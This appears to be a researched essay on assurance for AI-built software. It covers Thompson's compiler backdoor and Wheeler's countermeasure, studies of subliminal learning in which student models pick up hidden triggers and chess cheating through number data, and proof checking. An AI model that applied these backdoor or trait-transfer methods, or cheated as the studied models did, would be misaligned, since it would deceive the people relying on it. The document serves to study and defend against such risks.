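# How developers can justify confidence in systems built with AI-generated engineering work

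## What it means to justify confidence in AI-built systems

Assurance is the branch of engineering that deals with reasons for relying on a system. People who build flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems or medical devices have to justify in advance the claim that serious failures will be absent or rare enough. Their methods were mostly based on the assumption that human engineers did the work. At some companies, AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor, now write most of the new code and do part of the testing and reviewing.

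Suppose a developer is about to release a system written mostly by AI agents. Other agents wrote the tests, which pass, and another agent reviewed the changes before they were merged. Customers, a regulator or the developer's own board want to know why they can rely on the system. The question applies even to an ordinary web service, but it is more pressing for an AI model that will help build its successor.

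### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai cites the company's filing for a stock-market listing, which says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

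Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Nobody has measured the share across the whole industry, but it is probably lower outside companies that develop AI. The same article cites a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

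Anthropic and Google are reporting on themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* described all of Anthropic's June figures as "self-reported and unaudited", and the company's stock-market filing does not resolve this. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic warns in the same document that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic also does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company sells the coding agent that produces the code, so the figure is useful as advertising.

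Figures for engineers' output depend on how output is defined. In June Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. The company's filing for the third quarter gives a figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. An outsider cannot tell whether output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter or whether the two counts measure different things, the first describing a typical engineer and the second an average, which a few very heavy users can pull up.

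Research is harder to count than code, but there are measurements for some narrower tasks. Rai lists running experiments, processing training data, and automating evaluations and safety audits among the jobs that Anthropic increasingly gives to Claude. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the human had gone off on a detour, and compared the human's next step with a model's suggestion. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The judge was another Claude, and Anthropic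 acknowledges that the comparison was not like-for-like because it picked moments where the human had chosen badly.

According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which draws on a workforce report from Anthropic, agents at Anthropic first worked more hours than its human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the people directing them. These agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Human attention is therefore running short, which complicates any assurance plan that ends with a person reading the result.

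### A payment routine that passes every check

A small program can show what can go wrong. An online shop needs a routine to calculate the charge for a customer with a voucher. Someone writes a specification, which is a statement of what a system must do, in ordinary or formal language. It reads, "Take the price, add 20% tax, subtract the voucher." With price p, tax rate t and voucher v, the charge is p(1 + t) − v. One agent writes the routine. A second writes tests from the specification, including one that checks that a price of 100 and a voucher of 10 give a charge of 110. A third compares the code with the specification and approves it.

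However, the shop's tax rules apply the tax to the price after the voucher is deducted, so the correct charge is (p − v)(1 + t), which comes to 108. The shop's formula gives v × t more than this, so it overcharges every voucher customer by a fifth of the voucher's value. Customers without a voucher are charged correctly.

Every agent did its job, and verification, which checks that a system meets its stated specification, succeeded. But nobody carried out validation, which checks that the specification and the system built to it serve the real need. An agent could write a thousand more tests overnight, but they would make no difference if they all took their expected answers from the same sentence.

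In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI distinguish requirements, which describe the changes a system should bring about in the world, from specifications, which describe how the system should behave. Engineers first validate the requirements, then verify three things: that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements, that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification, and that any part of the implementation not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. If the shop had written down "tax is due on the amount paid" as a requirement, the first verification task would have exposed the mistake. The third matters for code written by agents. If the agent had added an unrequested log of customers' card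 numbers, the charges would still match the specification, but the log would create a security risk.

The shop could cite two kinds of evidence in its defence. Its test results are product evidence, which comes from examining or testing the finished system. Process evidence concerns how the system was made, including the methods, tools, people, reviews and records. The shop's process evidence would include the fact that three separate agents wrote, tested and approved the code, but also that all three worked from one sentence that no tax accountant had read. Bloomfield and Rushby accept both kinds, along with evidence about the environment in which the system will run.

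Both kinds depend on a trusted base, the parts that a check does not examine but that must be right for its result to mean anything. For the shop's tests, these include the compiler that turns the code into a running program, the software that runs the tests, and the figure of 110. That figure served as the test oracle, the engineering term for whatever decides whether a test's output is right, and it was wrong. A passing test shows that the routine and the oracle agree.

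### Felt confidence and justified confidence

The shop developer's feeling of confidence, however strong, is not evidence that the routine works. Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as the process of justifying claims about rare failure "so that it is rational to believe them", and they add that later experience should be highly likely to confirm those claims.

Justified confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the claims a developer holds with 95% confidence turn out true. People are often poorly calibrated when they judge their own work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Discounting the estimate was sensible, but working out the size of the discount requires an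 outside measurement.

A developer with justified confidence must also be willing to lower it when counter-evidence appears. When a voucher customer complains about a bill, a developer with good grounds for confidence rechecks the formula. If the developer instead replies that all tests passed, it is fair to ask what observation could have lowered their confidence. If none could have, the tests were not supporting that confidence.

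A developer's assurance that its system is sound may well be true, but it is weak evidence because a developer with an unsound system would often say the same. The same concern applies when a model grades work by models from its own family. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, but a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

Independence comes in degrees, and a review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was partly independent. Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the pace of Anthropic's AI development. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR interviewed staff and worked with internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier,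 and attributed much of the change to help from AI. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. But Anthropic supplied the data, its redactions limited how much detail METR could publish, and METR's own team disagreed on some points. The review is much better than a company's own estimate, but some way short of an audit in which the auditor decides what to examine and what to publish.

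Days later Anthropic made a related claim. Its safety policy contains a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company declares the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models. A forecast is weaker evidence than an observation, but this claim can reasonably rest on weaker evidence because it calls for more caution, and making it wrongly does less harm than wrongly denying that the threshold has been met. Waiting for observations could also delay the response. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's warning that data on its own pace arrive late, and that it might recognise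 a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

### The thesis and its rival

When a system's failures must be very rare, testing the finished system takes too long to justify confidence on its own, whoever built it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best prediction is an even chance of another n hours without failure. A commercial aircraft must suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would therefore have to last about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. With a thousand copies on test, it would still last more than a century.

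Developers can predict reliability further ahead if they have evidence besides testing. If engineers have examined the system's design and construction and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. For the first year of service, when few copies are in use, a developer might need confidence for only 100,000 hours, which would take 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. That is feasible, but the prediction depends on the engineers' 95% confidence, and for a system built by agents, someone has to explain what justifies that figure.

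Nobody can read a trained AI model the way a person can read the shop's routine in a minute, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding of such systems infeasible at present. If examining the product cannot supply the prior confidence, developers have to look for it in the process, including how they chose the training data, who wrote the evaluations, and who checked the people or agents that wrote them. When AI models do much of this work, confidence in the new model depends on confidence in the models that helped to make and check it. This leads to the thesis that alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, becomes a matter of justifying trust in a development process. Anthropic's stated position leans this way. Infobae reports that the company does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models fully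 autonomously without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

The rival view is that a finished system can be judged regardless of who or what built it. A routine that charges 108 when it should charge 108 is correct, whether a careful engineer, a careless one or an agent wrote it. An assessor who judges only the product doesn't need to trust the producer or know who it was. Evidence about the process is less direct, because an orderly process can still produce a faulty product, as the shop's did. The amount of testing needed is greatest where failures must be extremely rare, and many systems have no such requirement. For some programs, a mathematical proof can cover cases that no amount of testing would reach.

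Bloomfield and Rushby prefer designs that require less trust in the AI component. They would surround it with simpler guards, some conventionally engineered, that monitor it while it runs and intervene when it leaves safe limits. This helps only if someone has stated the limits correctly. For example, a guard that recalculated the shop's charges from the shop's specification would approve 110 every time.

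Each view probably holds up better for some systems than for others, and engineers argued over versions of both long before AI wrote any code. Four questions let readers compare cases as different as a compiler, an aircraft and a language model.

1. What exactly was the claim? "The routine meets its specification" and "the routine charges customers correctly" are different claims, and it is easy to offer evidence for the first as if it supported the second.
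2. What evidence supported it? The shop had test results and a record of review. It had nothing on whether the formula was the right one.
3. How far was the checker independent of the producer? The shop's three agents were separate, but they shared a specification and may have shared an underlying model, along with that model's blind spots.
4. What would an undetected error cost? The shop can refund two units of currency per voucher and apologise. For failures that kill people in aircraft or cars, Bloomfield and Rushby look for rates around one in a billion per hour, and for AI risks that some people call existential they suggest, speculatively, a rate a thousand times lower.

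## Thompson's compiler and trust in tools

The online shop's tests relied on a compiler that nobody at the shop had examined. A compiler translates source code, which programmers write and read, into an executable, which a processor runs. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) defines an executable as corresponding to its source code if running it always does what the source specifies, provided the machine works properly. Reviewers mostly read source code, so if the executable doesn't correspond to it, they haven't reviewed the program that actually runs.

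Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates. Compiling a C compiler written in C requires an existing C compiler, and developers normally use the previous version. Somebody must have started this chain another way, such as by writing machine code by hand, but few people could reconstruct it now. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) describes the ancestry of GCC, a very widely used compiler, as "completely lost to the sands of time".

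### A flaw with no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made this chain the subject of his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He leads up to his point with a harmless example. In C, the characters \v stand for a vertical tab, which has the code number 11. Suppose a programmer wants to add \v to the compiler. The tidy rule is "translate \v as \v", but the existing compiler rejects it because \v isn't yet legal C. So the programmer writes 11, builds and installs a new compiler, and then changes the source to the tidy rule. The new compiler accepts this rule, and every later version will translate \v as 11, although the number 11 no longer appears in the source.

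If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, the source would look just as correct, and each new compiler would inherit the error from the one before.

Thompson deliberately altered the compiler to recognise two programs, the Unix login program and the compiler itself. It added a rule to the login program that accepted a password of his choice, and whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it inserted both alterations. He could then delete them from the source, and anyone who rebuilt the compiler with the installed version would still get an altered one.

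A reviewer could read every line of the source and truthfully report that it contained no back door. Even a reviewer with no connection to Thompson would depend on his compiler to turn that source into the running program. If the reviewer missed the flaw, one person could log in as any user on every machine whose login program was built with that compiler.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and that no amount of checking the source would help. He could have hidden the same backdoor in other tools or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. Taken literally, Thompson's conclusion rules out trusting nearly any computer, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler and nobody also makes the chip.

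Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report that he could no longer identify. Wheeler traces it to Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an early operating system.

For decades most people knew the attack only from the lecture. Then Russ Cox (2023) published the original code in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. Thompson had sent it to him after remarking that nobody had ever asked for it. The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Cox ran it in an emulator of 1970s Unix, where the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the doctored one 12,918. He also retells how Thompson once got another group at Bell Labs to copy the doctored compiler. Because of a bug in Thompson's code, the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and eventually ended up with a clean compiler, but according to Thompson they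 never found out what the problem had been.

### Wheeler's second compiler

Rebuilding a compiler from its source and finding that the result matches the installed version does not prove that the compiler has not been tampered with. After Cox recompiled the doctored compiler once more to remove a difference in file names, it turned clean source into an exact copy of itself.

Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. Here A is the suspect executable, s is its source, T is the second compiler, and X(s) is what compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, a copy of A compiled s to produce A, so A(s) = A. The check then has three steps.

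1. Compile s with T to get B = T(s). B will normally differ from A at the level of bits, because the two compilers translate in different ways. But if T translated correctly, B behaves as s specifies.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C = B(s).
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, then A and B are two translations of the same program and should produce the same output from the same input. So B(s) = A(s), which means that C = A. If A is doctored, its back door can't get into B, because A wasn't used to make B. C is then clean and doesn't match A. The difference in length between Cox's two compilers would have been enough to reveal the back door. The check would also catch the mistyped 12 if T had the right value for \v, because B and C would get 11 from T while A still contained 12.

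Many compilers are built by a different "parent" compiler, and Wheeler's first paper on the method, in 2005, couldn't handle them. The 2009 version handles them by using T to compile the parent's source, then using the result to compile s.

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* corrects misunderstandings about what the method requires. The parent compiler must be deterministic, so that the same input with the same settings always gives the same executable, but two different compilers need not give identical output. T must be able to compile the parent's source, but it can be slow and produce slow code. It can even contain malicious code, as long as compiling the parent's source doesn't trigger it. The defender chooses T, and can do so after the attacker has acted.

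The comparison depends on the two compilers being independent. As Cox points out, a match means that either both are clean or both were doctored in the same way. Programmers working separately make some of the same honest mistakes, as the Knight–Leveson experiment found, but two compilers would share a back door only if someone had subverted both or they had a compromised ancestor in common.

Wheeler supported the method with a formal proof and tried it on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC, which took several attempts. In his acknowledgements, he thanks a colleague for working out why the method failed in cases where it should have succeeded. A mismatch therefore needs investigation before anyone concludes that a compiler was sabotaged.

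A match proves only that the executable corresponds to the source, which lets a reviewer read the source and know that it describes the program that runs. In 2016 developers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled. Wheeler gives this as an example of something his check typically wouldn't detect. A match also doesn't show that the source describes a correct compiler, a claim that formally verified compilers such as CompCert address.

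### Reproducible builds and a readable seed

Comparing executables bit by bit is useful only if untampered builds of the same source are identical, and many aren't. Compilers and build tools put the build time, directory, username or source filename into the executable. The Reproducible Builds project helps developers remove such differences. Then anyone can rebuild a program from its published source and check that the distributed copy matches.

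Cox works on the programming language Go, whose compiler is now written in Go. Its developers build each release with an earlier one, so anyone can start from version 1.4, which was written in C, and work forward to the current executables. No compiler in that sequence has to compile itself, which leaves no place for a back door like Thompson's. The Go team has also used its published tools to verify a copy of Go distributed with Ubuntu, a version of Linux, without using Ubuntu. But even for open-source systems, Cox writes, "approximately no one" checks that the distributed executables match the source.

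Rebuilding still needs a first compiler. "Bootstrappable builds" shrink it to something a person can read in full. *Bootstrapping a C compiler* proposes starting with a tiny handwritten program that only converts typed hexadecimal digits into binary, and building up to a C compiler. Guix, a system for building and distributing software, starts from a 357-byte seed. In a 2023 mailing-list discussion, one participant objected that just fetching the seed involves megabytes of other software. Orians (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, replied that the seed was available in print.

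Orians also argued that double-compiling achieves nothing unless the defender already has a trusted compiler, or two that don't share a compromise, and that the trusted one comes from bootstrapping. Wheeler replied that his dissertation explains how to obtain either, and that the two approaches complement each other. Orians is right about the condition, but bootstrapping is not the only way to meet it. With either method, the defender still has to trust the processor. Wheeler notes that checking whether two chips are identical is fundamentally harder than comparing two files, and that in 2016 researchers demonstrated a way to sabotage a processor that a single employee at a chip factory could carry out.

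Wheeler accepts that everyone has to trust others. In his view, the problem was that nobody had a practical way to check the executable independently, and his method largely provides one for compilers. This supports judging the product regardless of who made it.

### A preference passed on through numbers

AI models now help make other models by writing and filtering training data, labelling which of two answers is better and grading the results. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that looks much like Thompson's, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A "teacher" model is given a standing instruction such as "You love owls". The experimenters ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune (further train)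 a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but is never given the instruction. When the experimenters later ask the student to name its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats. It named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and 87% of the time when they limited training to a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Five months earlier, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect was a fragile by-product of such adapters. Feng and colleagues make the stronger case. They reproduced the earlier pattern, traced it to the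 use of one learning rate for adapters of every size, and found strong transfer without any adapter once the student had 500,000 examples.

Another finding by Nief and colleagues still holds. Their student model named the wolf in 50% of answers when tested with the standing instruction used in its training, and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Feng and colleagues kept the instruction the same throughout, so their results don't show how far the effect extends beyond it.

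In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more consequential than a fondness for cats from teacher models to student models. They trained one teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on number sequences from that teacher replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none of the others. Another teacher had been steered to cheat at a computer chess game that can be won only by cheating. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. The paper presents these results as proof that such transfer can happen, but makes no claim about how often it happens in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

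### How far a shared base matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions and removed anything about spelling or counting. Training on these answers raised the accuracy of a student from the same base from 27.3% to 59.8%, but a student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as before. Nemotron could learn the task, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

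*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training a student on the resulting numbers pushes it in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, so a push that means "cat" in one may mean nothing in another. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues could not reproduce all of the letter-counting skill with a single direction.

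Later work found that the same-base condition usually holds but has exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small open models, comparing each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. Among Pythia students that shared a base with their teacher, 97% beat every control, and the median gain for those that did was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

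The gap closed with a different training method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. Preferences then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The teacher's probabilities include those for animal words even when the text mentions no animals, which explains much of this transfer. Even so, choosing a teacher from another model family protects developers less than the first results suggested.

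### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

In both cases, inspecting the readable material reveals nothing, and the flaw comes from the tool that processed it. Models copy much less exactly, however. The version of Thompson's compiler that Cox ran reproduced its back door exactly, while every student model in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments showed the trait less strongly than its teacher. Without reinforcement, a trait passed on at partial strength might well fade over several generations.

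Wheeler's check also needs identical builds, which model training doesn't produce in practice. Large training runs split their arithmetic across many processors, so the order in which numbers are added can vary. Because computers round each sum, a different order can give a slightly different answer, and small differences grow over millions of steps. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training, and they would also have to preserve the same software, hardware and data. If a second run produces different weights, nobody can tell from the mismatch whether a hidden trait or a rounding error caused it.

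Reproducing a model perfectly would still achieve less than reproducing a compiler. When a rebuilt compiler matches the original, a reviewer can read the source instead of the executable. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code, and these don't specify how the model will behave. If retraining gave identical weights, that would prove that the stated recipe produced the model. In the cat example, a reviewer who read the whole recipe would find 25,800 lists of numbers and nothing about cats.

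The remaining option is to compare behaviour. The letter-counting experiment included a control student trained on the same questions and settings, but with answers from an unmodified model. It stayed at 26.6%, so the gain must have come from the teacher. But the experimenters knew to test letter counting. Unlike double-compiling, which exposes a difference without anyone having to guess what the back door does, a behavioural comparison finds only the traits that somebody thinks to measure. It can miss even those. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify acquired traits from the changes in an adapter's weights, without access to the training data. This is closer to examining the executable,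 though so far researchers have tried it on traits they planted themselves.

Developers who can't check a model against a readable source must rely more on records of how it was made, including which model wrote its training data and how that data was used in training. Those records can be wrong too. Tang and colleagues wanted to compare models that differed only in their random starting weights, and the published PolyPythia set was supposed to include some. They found that the models labelled as having different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train replacements.

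## Proofs of correctness, from CompCert to AI-written proofs

Wheeler's check can establish that an executable corresponds to its source code, but the source code may still be wrong. Testing finds some of its mistakes by running the program on particular inputs, such as a price of 100 and a voucher of 10 for the shop's routine. To prove the routine correct, someone derives from its text that it returns p(1 + t) − v for every price p and voucher v. Tony Hoare set out rules for such derivations in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), and in the following decade some computer scientists hoped that proof would largely replace testing.

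Proof is therefore the best hope for anyone who wants to judge a finished system without trusting its producer. People have argued for nearly fifty years about how much it can establish.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people would never believe program proofs the way mathematicians believe theorems. A printed proof convinces mathematicians only after colleagues read it, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who had proved contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. Opinion shifted only when a third group independently reached the American result.

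A proof about a real program would get none of this attention. It would have thousands of steps, nearly all of them trivial, and no idea that anybody would want to tell a colleague. De Millo and his co-authors also raised a second objection, which has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other informally, and no proof covers that step.

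Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs about programs, replied in a letter that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that he didn't want a general election to decide which. He was right about validity, but a developer also needs reason to believe that a particular long proof is valid. In 1979 that usually meant relying on people who had the patience to read it.

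### Programs and machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). The word "program" can mean a text that describes the steps of an abstract machine, or the thing that makes a physical computer behave as it does. He argued that a proof can be conclusive about the text, but that claims about what the program makes a physical computer do are like claims in physics, which only observation can support.

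Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer had misrepresented their field and that the editors should never have printed the article. Their anger is understandable, since few of them thought a proof could rule out hardware faults. But the distinction matters in practice, because proofs about programs normally assume that memory keeps whatever the program last wrote to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

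Avra Cohn made nearly the same point as Fetzer from inside the field. She had formally verified part of the design of Viper, a British microprocessor intended for safety-critical uses. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she warned readers not to overestimate that proof, because engineers can prove things only about a description of a chip, not that the description matches the chip or captures what the designers wanted. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed Viper, sued the Ministry of Defence over how the ministry had described the proof, but the company went into liquidation before a court could hear the case.

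### A checker small enough to trust

Proof assistants are programs in which people write proofs in a formal language. Many are built around a kernel, a small piece of code that only checks each step of a proof against a fixed list of logical rules. Given "A" and "if A then B", the kernel accepts "B" as the next step. If a step fits no rule, the kernel rejects the proof. The software that searches for proofs can be large and buggy, and the person or AI model using it can be careless or dishonest, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In HOL Light, one of the smallest of these systems, the kernel is about 400 lines long.

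This answers the first objection from 1979, because nobody has to read the thousands of trivial steps. The social process still happens, but it now applies to the kernel, which specialists study and thousands of people use on unrelated proofs. Kernels do have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2019) that developers of the proof assistant Coq had found about one critical bug a year. A second kernel written by other people gives some protection, much as Wheeler's second compiler does, but both kernels still depend on the compilers that build them and the processors that run them.

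In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack separated two questions. A kernel can decide whether a text is a proof in the formal system, but a person has to read the theorem and every definition it uses to decide whether the theorem means what people take it to mean. Fetzer's objection also stands, because a kernel checks only descriptions, not the machine itself.

### CompCert

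CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria wrote and proved correct in Coq. Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 76% were proof. Another 10% defined the meaning of the languages involved, which is the part a sceptic would need to read.

The theorem applies when CompCert compiles a C program without reporting an error and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. In that case, the compiled program's observable behavior, including its input and output and whether it ever stops, is one that the rules of C allow for the source program.

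The theorem covers less than a customer might assume. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It doesn't cover how fast the compiled program runs or whether the computer has enough memory to run it. At the time of Leroy's article, the theorem also left out the first stage, which reads the program's text, and the last, in which other tools turn CompCert's output into an executable. Later versions verified much of the first stage. Anyone relying on the theorem also had to trust Leroy's formal accounts of C and the processor, Coq itself, and the tools that turned the Coq development into a program that runs.

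Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, who did not work on CompCert, tested it rigorously using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have a single correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tested.

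CompCert had bugs too. Some were in the unverified part that read the source code, and others came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number within an instruction. CompCert sometimes generated instructions with numbers that were too big, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. This is a small example of the problem Fetzer had described, in which a proof is sound but its model of the machine is slightly wrong. Csmith found no errors in the verified middle of the compiler after about six years of processor time, though it found errors in that part of every other compiler it tested. This is strong evidence because the testers were looking for bugs.

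Engineers have used CompCert to compile control software for emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants, where a single undetected error in the compiled code might keep a generator from starting.

### Where verified systems break

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which groups of servers keep consistent copies of data. The teams that built these systems had proved that they could handle lost messages and crashed servers. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading code and testing. Some of the bugs made servers crash or give clients wrong answers.

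Eleven of the bugs were in the ordinary code between the verified program and the operating system. One of these could cause a server to lose data if it crashed while updating its saved state. Three more bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols, the intricate rules for reaching agreement. These rules usually cause trouble in such systems, and the teams had worked hardest to prove them correct.

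The proofs worked as intended, and the remaining errors were in the assumptions around them, so testers can concentrate there. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit aimed at those assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

For most of this history the main obstacle was labour, because few companies could spend three person-years proving one compiler correct. AI has quickly reduced the labour required. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that in early September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in about 13 million lines so that a computer could check every step. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands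 of pages that no human had fully understood, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Independent experts have told the magazine that they are satisfied with Axiom's formalisations, although De Millo and his co-authors had predicted that nobody would believe such a proof.

The largest test of AI-written proofs is now in research mathematics, and it began in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model solved ten open problems, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

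On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems the model had attempted at 4,000, and reports OpenAI's claim to have solved 63% of the 372 fully and special cases of another 27%. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI counted 300 formalised results, or about 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained after three withdrawals. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. On either figure, most of the results had no machine-checked proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

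OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who noticed the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Discovery by outside experts would be stronger evidence of how well the company checks its own work before publishing.

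thezvi (2026) noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. Three is a small number, but this is what one would expect if the checking works, because Lean's kernel would have rejected a sign error that broke the argument. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

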